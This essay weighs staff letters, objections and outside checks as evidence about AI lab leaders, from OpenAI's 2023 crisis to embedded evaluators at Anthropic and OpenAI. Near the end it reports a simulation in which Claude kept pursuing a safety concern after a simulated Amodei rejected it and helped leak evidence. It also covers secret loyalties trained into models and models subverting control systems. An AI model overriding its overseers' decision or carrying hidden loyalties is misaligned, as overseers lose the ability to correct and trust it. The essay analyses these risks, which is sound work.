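The case against Altman also has weaknesses. Most of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati, so the two executives are not independent witnesses. Sutskever never spoke to several of the people whose experiences he described, including the lawyer at the centre of the dispute over safety approval. In his deposition he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Both executives now run companies that compete with OpenAI, though the memo was written before either left. Sutskever said he still had a financial stake in OpenAI, so he could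 lose money by damaging its reputation.

Accusers can repeat each other as easily as supporters can, and some of the people who accused Altman had bad motives. Farrow said rivals were spreading damaging claims about Altman's private life, and that he and Marantz had found no evidence for them after months of checking.

### Altman's answer and the outside review

Altman rejects this description. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court. In 2024, he had said that he "significantly" disagreed with Toner's memory of events. He answered her complaint about ChatGPT's launch by saying that the underlying model had been available for about eight months and that he had often discussed release plans with the board. According to Farrow, Altman also admitted that being a people-pleaser had caused him some problems and said he had changed over time.

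Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing. They also found that the old board had acted within its powers but too hastily, without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

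The finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal doesn't show that he told the truth, because a board is rarely obliged to fire a chief executive, even one who has misled it. The lawyers also concluded that the directors had described their reasons accurately in November 2023. This means that the directors sincerely thought Altman lacked candour, but they could have been mistaken.

OpenAI did not publish the full report. Toner and McCauley objected to this, but *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* points out that companies usually keep such reports private. It also counts at least five directors who presumably read the findings and still wanted Altman in charge. This is some evidence in his favour, although Taylor and Summers had joined the board in the deal that brought him back. The essay judged that the public evidence, if anything, counted against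 Altman having made an egregious attempt to mislead the board. That judgement is harder to defend now that Sutskever and Murati have testified.

The letter was weak evidence that Altman had been honest throughout, even if he was, because almost everyone who signed it was guessing whether he had done the one thing the board accused him of.

### Kalanick at Uber and Demoulas at Market Basket

Staff had rallied behind ousted leaders before. Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber in June 2017 after several large investors demanded it. Within days, more than 1,000 of its roughly 14,000 employees had signed a petition to bring him back in some operating role.

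The signers knew about many of Uber's problems. That February, a former engineer, Susan Fowler, had written publicly about sexual harassment at the company and her managers' failure to deal with it, and Uber had since fired about 20 people. But hardly any signers could have known that hackers had stolen data on 57 million riders and drivers in 2016, or that Uber had paid the hackers $100,000 and concealed the theft. Uber disclosed this five months after the petition. Kalanick had reportedly known about the theft since late 2016. A jury later convicted Uber's former security chief of covering it up, but prosecutors never charged Kalanick.

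Most Uber employees didn't sign the petition, so declining was easy and those who did sign probably meant it. Although the petition looks weaker than OpenAI's letter because so few people signed it, it is decent evidence that a minority of the staff sincerely admired Kalanick. It provides no evidence about the hidden hack.

In June 2014 the board of Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England, fired the company's president, Arthur T. Demoulas. A rival branch of his family controlled the board. In response, warehouse workers and drivers stopped deliveries, managers joined the protests, and customers stayed away from stores with bare shelves. The staff had no union to protect them, and the company fired eight of the organisers. The protest ended in late August, when Arthur T. agreed to buy out the rival branch for about $1.5 billion.

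The workers knew from experience what sort of employer he was. He paid them well, shared profits with them, and had the company make up the losses in their profit-sharing fund after the 2008 financial crisis. When people who have worked for a boss for years risk their wages to support him, their loyalty is strong evidence of how he treats his staff.

His opponents on the board complained instead about how he spent the company's money and whether he accepted the directors' authority. Cashiers knew little more about these matters than customers did. In September 2025 the board fired him again, accusing him of resisting oversight, which he disputed. This time the main shareholders behind the board were his three sisters, who had taken his side in 2014. He may have been right both times, but his staff's loyalty couldn't show whether he was.

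| Case | What the staff knew | What they risked | How independent they were | Whether the leader wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI letter, 2023 | A lot about the crisis, little about the accusation | Little by signing, perhaps a lot by refusing | Barely, as the count rose in public | Yes |
| Uber petition, 2017 | The public scandals but not the hidden hack | Little either way | More, as most staff didn't sign | Probably |
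| Market Basket protest, 2014 | How he treated staff but not how he dealt with the board | Wages and jobs | Partly, as they acted together | Yes |
| Sutskever's memo, 2023 | Some incidents directly, many through Murati | His job and his relationship with Altman | Partly, as he relied on Murati | No |

### What a letter is worth in numbers

As an invented example, suppose an outsider is 90% confident that a leader is trustworthy, or odds of 9 to 1. If he is trustworthy, the probability that most of his staff will sign a letter backing him in a crisis is 0.6. If he isn't, it is 0.4, since staff may still like him or want to protect their shares. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, so a letter raises the odds to 13.5 to 1 and her confidence to only about 93%.

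Now suppose she instead learns that one senior colleague, who has worked closely with the leader and seen the relevant facts, objects to him. Honest leaders sometimes face such objections too, because colleagues misunderstand or resent them, so the probability of an objection is 0.02 if he is trustworthy and 0.2 if he isn't. This ratio of 0.1 lowers the odds that he is trustworthy from 9:1 to 0.9:1, and her confidence falls to about 47%. If she learns of both the letter and the objection, and they are independent, her confidence is about 57%.

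One objection outweighs the letter here. The objection would be ten times as likely if the leader were untrustworthy as if he were trustworthy, while the letter is only one and a half times as likely if he is trustworthy as if he isn't. The number of signatures isn't part of the calculation, which may seem strange when there are more than 700.

The signatures are not independent evidence about the leader, because the signers heard the same announcement, faced the same loss of money and watched the same total rise. If they were independent, and each person were just 5% more likely to sign for a trustworthy leader than for an untrustworthy one, 700 signatures would multiply the odds that the leader is trustworthy by 1.05^700, or about 680 trillion, which is more confidence than any letter could justify.

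Survey statisticians use a formula that gives a rough idea of how much such overlap matters. If *n* answers are all correlated with one another to the same degree, *ρ*, they are about as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.1, OpenAI's 747 signatures are worth about ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two. However many people sign, the result can't exceed 1/*ρ*. And even those two signatures might show only that staff wanted the company to survive.

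The choice of probabilities matters a great deal, as the table shows. Every row starts from 90% confidence in the leader.

| Evidence | Probability if trustworthy | Probability if untrustworthy | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass letter, as above | 0.6 | 0.4 | 93% |
| Mass letter when everyone's shares depend on his return | 0.9 | 0.85 | 90.5% |
| Mass letter from staff who have seen the evidence against him | 0.6 | 0.1 | 98% |
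| Mass letter when untrustworthy leaders are better at winning support | 0.4 | 0.6 | 86% |
| Informed objection, as above | 0.02 | 0.2 | 47% |
| Objection in a company full of rivalries | 0.1 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Objection that other witnesses confirm under oath | 0.005 | 0.2 | 18% |

The second row probably comes closest to OpenAI in 2023. People who think Altman is a skilled manipulator would prefer the fourth, in which the letter counts slightly against him. For the memo, his defenders can choose the sixth row, citing the executives' ambitions and the second-hand stories. His critics can choose the seventh, citing Murati's and Toner's testimony, though much of Sutskever's evidence came from Murati.

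The example also leaves out the firing, which was itself evidence. Suppose a board has a 1% chance of firing a trustworthy leader over his candour in a given period, and a 5% chance of firing an untrustworthy one. News of the firing should cut the outsider's confidence from 90% to 64%, and the letter would raise it only to 73%. She shouldn't also count the executives' objection against him in full, because the directors were partly acting on it.

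### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026 a much larger group, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that their leaders also liked but that wasn't about any leader. They warn that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

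The signers wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down later. They were not asking anyone to pause, as Stan (2026) explained in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

The letter's signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. On the day it appeared, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

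The letter is valuable evidence of what lab staff believe about risk. An OpenAI employee may know nothing about what Altman told his board, but she knows better than anyone what worries her. The number of signers therefore matters more here than it did in 2023. Korbak and colleagues report 394 from OpenAI. Dozens of signers also added comments. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years testing what AI can do, wrote that the recent pace of progress had still been "a shock". John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate, so that each would know the others saw the problem too.

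The letter's 394 signatures don't refute leogao's guess that few of his OpenAI colleagues took the risk of extinction seriously, because someone can want the option of slowing down without expecting extinction. The signatures also don't show what share of staff agree with the letter, since nobody has published how many people saw it and declined to sign.

The letter provides almost no evidence about the leaders' own conduct. Signers didn't need to know what their leaders did in private, and those at OpenAI and Anthropic were agreeing with their employers' official position. The signers blamed the danger on competition, which puts every company under pressure not to slow down alone, so no leader had to admit to anything. An executive who was hiding a failed safety test could have signed as comfortably as an honest one, so an executive's signature shouldn't change anyone's confidence in them.

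The letter is also weak evidence that staff would speak up against their leaders. The current OpenAI employees who signed the *Right to Warn* letter, which OpenAI had not endorsed, did so anonymously. According to Korbak and colleagues, Jasmine Wang coined the term "pacing". OpenAI endorsed a letter built around her idea, then fired her and two other researchers about two months later, in October 2026.

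*Pacing the Frontier* could still become useful evidence about leaders. By signing it, Amodei publicly asked the government to help build tools for slowing AI down. If Anthropic quietly lobbied against such tools, the employees who handled the lobbying could compare it with what he signed.

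## Whether employees can stop their leaders, and what other checks add

An employee who catches leaders quietly working against a policy they publicly signed can object, but the leaders can ignore her. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, objected for about six years at the FBI laboratory. Staff can stop a leader only if ignoring them has consequences for the leader. Most staff can create those consequences by withholding their work, so their power depends on how hard they are to replace.

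### Project Maven and the campaigns that followed

The best-known success was at Google in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage, but few employees knew until early that year. More than 3,000 employees then signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Google published principles for AI that ruled out building weapons.

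Fewer than one in twenty Google employees signed, but the signers had several advantages. Machine-learning engineers were scarce and rivals wanted them. The contract was also small, at least at first. Managers told staff it was worth $9 million, though The Intercept reported emails in which Google expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year. Once employees knew about Maven, nobody disputed the basic facts. The signers were objecting to lawful work, so they didn't have to prove that anyone had lied.

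They stopped Google's part in the project, but the Pentagon continued it with other contractors, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons.

Later campaigns mostly did worse. In 2019 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a $479 million contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets, and Satya Nadella refused. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon share with the Israeli government. Google said the fired employees had disrupted colleagues' work, and it kept the contract. The next month about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the lab to end its military ties. That summer, some of them told *TIME* they had received no meaningful response.

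Microsoft employees had a partial success in 2025. They had been protesting the Israeli military's use of the company's cloud services, and Microsoft had fired several of them. In August the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The next month Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services but kept other Israeli contracts. It credited the newspaper's reporting, so the protesters may have helped mainly by keeping attention on the issue until reporters found evidence.

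We can't calculate a success rate from these famous cases, and they all concern policies that the companies defended openly. A single employee is more of a threat to leaders who are hiding a crime. At Wirecard, for example, Pav Gill relied on documents rather than the support of a large group of colleagues.

### Why one objector is weak and many are strong

Suppose a lab's leaders expect to gain $100 million by releasing a model early, and that replacing a researcher costs $2 million in recruitment and delay. If one researcher resigns over the decision, the leaders can still expect to gain $98 million. If more than 50 resign, the early release loses money. These figures are invented, and they probably understate the difference between one resignation and many, because colleagues can cover for one missing person but not for half a team.

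Employees who would all resign together may still do nothing, because each is waiting for the others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in one person's willingness to act can determine whether a whole group does. Suppose that, of 100 employees, one will walk out alone, another will walk out once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The first person leaves, the second follows, and eventually everyone has gone. But if the second person waits for two others instead of one, the first person leaves and nobody follows.

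The two workforces are almost equally angry, but one can overrule its leaders, while in the other only one employee resigns. An outsider who saw only that resignation would badly underestimate how many employees agreed with it.

Employees can coordinate in support of a leader much more easily than against him. His supporters can circulate a letter openly and publish a running count of signatures. His opponents have to find each other without knowing who will report them, often on messaging systems that the company controls.

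### When staff side with the leader against the board

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman. A board may have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive, but doing so could destroy the company if most of the staff would leave with him. By threatening to leave, employees who are hard to replace can therefore protect a bad leader as effectively as they can restrain one.

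In a 2025 discussion of Anthropic's governance on LessWrong, one commenter proposed that Dario Amodei tell his staff clearly that he wouldn't manoeuvre aggressively against the board, or the trust that helps choose it, if either tried to remove him. He would also tell them not to join efforts to undermine the board's legal power. Outsiders couldn't verify this unless he said it publicly, but the commenter thought it would still constrain him because so much of his power comes from his employees' loyalty.

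Such a promise would matter most to a loyal employee whose colleagues were pressing her to sign a letter. At OpenAI, refusing to sign looked like disloyalty. With the promise in place, she could say that she was doing what Amodei had asked, and her refusal would look more like loyalty.

A leader who would deceive his board might also break this promise, or say that the directors' bad faith had released him from it. His friends could organise a letter without him. In a fast-growing company, many employees would have joined after he made the promise, which is a good reason to make it publicly and repeat it.

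The proposal would also make it harder for employees to challenge a board that is mistaken. OpenAI's directors gave their staff no examples of the dishonesty they alleged, and employees who had promised to stay out of the dispute would have lost their best means of demanding an explanation. A narrower promise might work better. Staff would remain free to question the board but would agree not to threaten a mass resignation before hearing its reasons.

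The commenter doubted that Amodei had made any such statement. They still considered Anthropic the best governed of the companies trying to build human-level AI, partly because of private knowledge of its executives, but said this was not a very high bar.

### What changes when AI does more of the work

All of this assumes that a lab can't run without its people. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought consider what happens if that stops being true. They are mainly concerned with a small group seizing control of a country. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI could take over their jobs. Davidson and colleagues warn that leaders could make this AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of to the law. A few insiders might also train a secret loyalty into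 a model, which could then pass it on to its successors, or a handful of people might keep the most capable systems for their own use.

The same reasoning applies to lesser misconduct inside a lab. If hiding a failed safety test takes fifty people, and each has an independent 10% chance of speaking up, somebody almost certainly will. If AI agents run the test, analyse the results and draft the summary, perhaps only three people need to know, and the chance that at least one speaks up falls to 27%. An outsider who initially saw a 10% chance of a hidden failure would then lower that estimate only to about 7.5% after hearing nothing.

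Employees would also lose bargaining power. If AI can do three quarters of a departing researcher's work, losing her costs the lab $500,000 instead of $2 million. Offsetting a $100 million gain would then take 200 resignations instead of 50, and by that time the lab might not employ 200 researchers.

Labs have not reached that point, but AI already does a good deal of their research. METR, the outside organisation that examines Anthropic's risk reports, found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that using AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland told a House of Commons committee that the company broadly agreed (White, 2026).

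Researchers may stay powerful even as AI speeds up research. A researcher who directs a hundred AI agents produces far more than she did alone, so for a while losing her may hurt the lab more than it used to. Her power would fall only once the agents could do the work without her, but it might then fall quickly.

AI agents may also be easier to audit than people, because an instruction to an agent normally leaves a record that an investigator could search, while two executives can agree on a lie in person without leaving one. This helps only if the executives can't delete the record or decide who reads it.

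AI systems themselves might object. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude kept pursuing a safety concern after a simulated Amodei had rejected it, and helped a fictional employee leak the evidence. But one sceptic cautioned that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome.

Leaders decide how their lab trains its models, so they could train out any tendency the models have to report leaders' misconduct. They would also have a legitimate reason to do so, since most customers don't want software that leaks their files. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and to audit them for secret loyalties. The auditors would need to be independent of the lab's leaders, since the models might be loyal to them.

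### Evaluators inside the labs

Several kinds of outsider can make up for what staff lack, but each depends on somebody else for access.

| Check | What it can see | Who can restrict it | Weakness of staff it makes good |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and data, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Anthropic | Staff can rarely publish what they find |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, training data and records | OpenAI | The same, on a few technical questions |
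| Boards and trusts | Almost anything they know to ask for | Executives, who supply most of their information | Staff can't remove a leader |
| Regulators with confidential channels | What staff tell them and what the law lets them demand | Lawmakers, courts and companies' secrecy agreements | Staff fear the cost of going public |

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Six METR staff began working in Anthropic's offices the next month. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), their access resembles that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what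 falls within those categories.

This improves on the earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review for METR, although it removed nothing.

METR soon learned something an outsider couldn't have, which was that Anthropic was less certain about how much AI had sped up its research than its public risk report suggested. In that report, released in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speedup, but one of less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading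 indicators implied 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public report may have been a fair summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it was worded more confidently than the private one, and only someone who had read both could tell. Anthropic employees with access to both could also have noticed the difference, but they would have been taking a risk by announcing it, whereas doing so was METR's job.

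Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence missing. When the Commons committee asked about the redactions on 4 December, White refused to provide the unredacted report, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

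Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is not independent enough to deserve that trust. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such close ties to a client would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

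METR's published disagreement over the early-warning threshold is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, though the disagreement was mild. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could say so publicly, which should alarm outsiders, but it couldn't make the company do anything. Anthropic has said it aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. It also accepts, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the lab they examine.

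Altman promised employee-like access as well, but the programme OpenAI announced in November offers much less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the systems meant to control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

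Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, and can read models' raw chains of thought. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most capable. But Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

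The rules about conversations matter more for an employee with a secret to report. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who approaches them and whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved. Apollo also can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

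These rules could stop an assessor from publishing office gossip as fact, but they also mean that an engineer who suspects a cover-up can't discuss it with Apollo in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed but thought it didn't fulfil Altman's promise.

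The assessors at OpenAI are also there to study models, not executives. They might discover that a model was less safe than the company had claimed, but if Altman misled a colleague about what the lawyers had approved, as Mira Murati testified he did, they would be unlikely to find out unless she told them.

### Boards and trusts

Unlike employees and evaluators, a board can fire the chief executive, but it often knows less than they do. Anthropic tries to strengthen its board with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to put the company's mission ahead of its profits. In the LessWrong discussion, an Anthropic employee said that the trust's special shares entitled it to appoint a majority of the directors. Trustees also received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before Anthropic released it, and the company consulted them about changes to its Responsible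 Scaling Policy.

The commenter who proposed Amodei's promise accepted that the trust had strong legal powers but doubted that it used them independently. The trustees weren't working full-time on Anthropic, neither the trustees nor the directors included an outside expert on AI safety, and executives seemed to have a lot of influence over appointments. The employee denied that executives controlled appointments and complained that critics rarely understood how boards normally work. The commenter replied that normal oversight would be far too weak for a company building something so dangerous.

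One of the critic's suggestions is that a member of Anthropic's alignment science team report regularly to the trustees. Ideally, this person would work for the trust, own no Anthropic shares, and be someone Anthropic couldn't fire. The trustees would then hear from somebody who understood the research and had little reason to flatter the executives. But one person can't see everything, and colleagues might become guarded around someone they knew was reporting on them.

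### Regulators who talk to ordinary staff

Employees can also take what they know to the government. Van Loo (2026), in *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, argues that US regulators should make it much easier for ordinary staff to talk to them in confidence. His examples of these "core employees" include computer engineers, pharmaceutical scientists and sales agents. Regulators now rely more on companies' lawyers, auditors and compliance officers. There are at least as many of them as there are patrolling police officers in the US, but they don't do the work they are checking.

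Van Loo complains that a core employee with an ethical concern has little choice except to become a whistleblower, which often ruins her career. The law protects her best when she reports something that harms shareholders, such as securities fraud, and less when she objects to something that harms the public but makes money, as skipping an expensive safety test might. She would risk much less in a confidential conversation than by making a public accusation. Van Loo thinks regulators could offer more such conversations under powers they already have. He also wants society to expect private employees to serve the public as well as their shareholders.

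He quotes a claim that private employees detect and prevent more crime than regulators, law enforcement and auditors combined. But in Dyck and colleagues' sample of large corporate frauds, regulators and auditors exposed 46 cases and employees exposed 26. If fear keeps many employees quiet, though, their poor record is a reason to try his proposal.

Suppose five people know about some misconduct, and each independently has a 10% chance of going public but a 30% chance of telling a regulator in confidence. The chance that at least one goes public is 41%, while the chance that at least one tells the regulator is 83%. If the regulator acts on only half of such warnings, the chance of any action falls to about 42%, hardly better than the chance of a public accusation. Regulators can mishandle good warnings, as Germany's BaFin did when it suspected Wirecard's critics instead of Wirecard. A regulator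 of AI labs would need people who could tell a dangerous shortcut from a sensible one, and the power to demand the records that prove it.

Like an anonymous reporting line, a confidential channel offers less protection in a small team. An examiner could help by interviewing everyone on the team every few months, whether or not anything seems wrong, so that the company can't tell from the meetings who complained.
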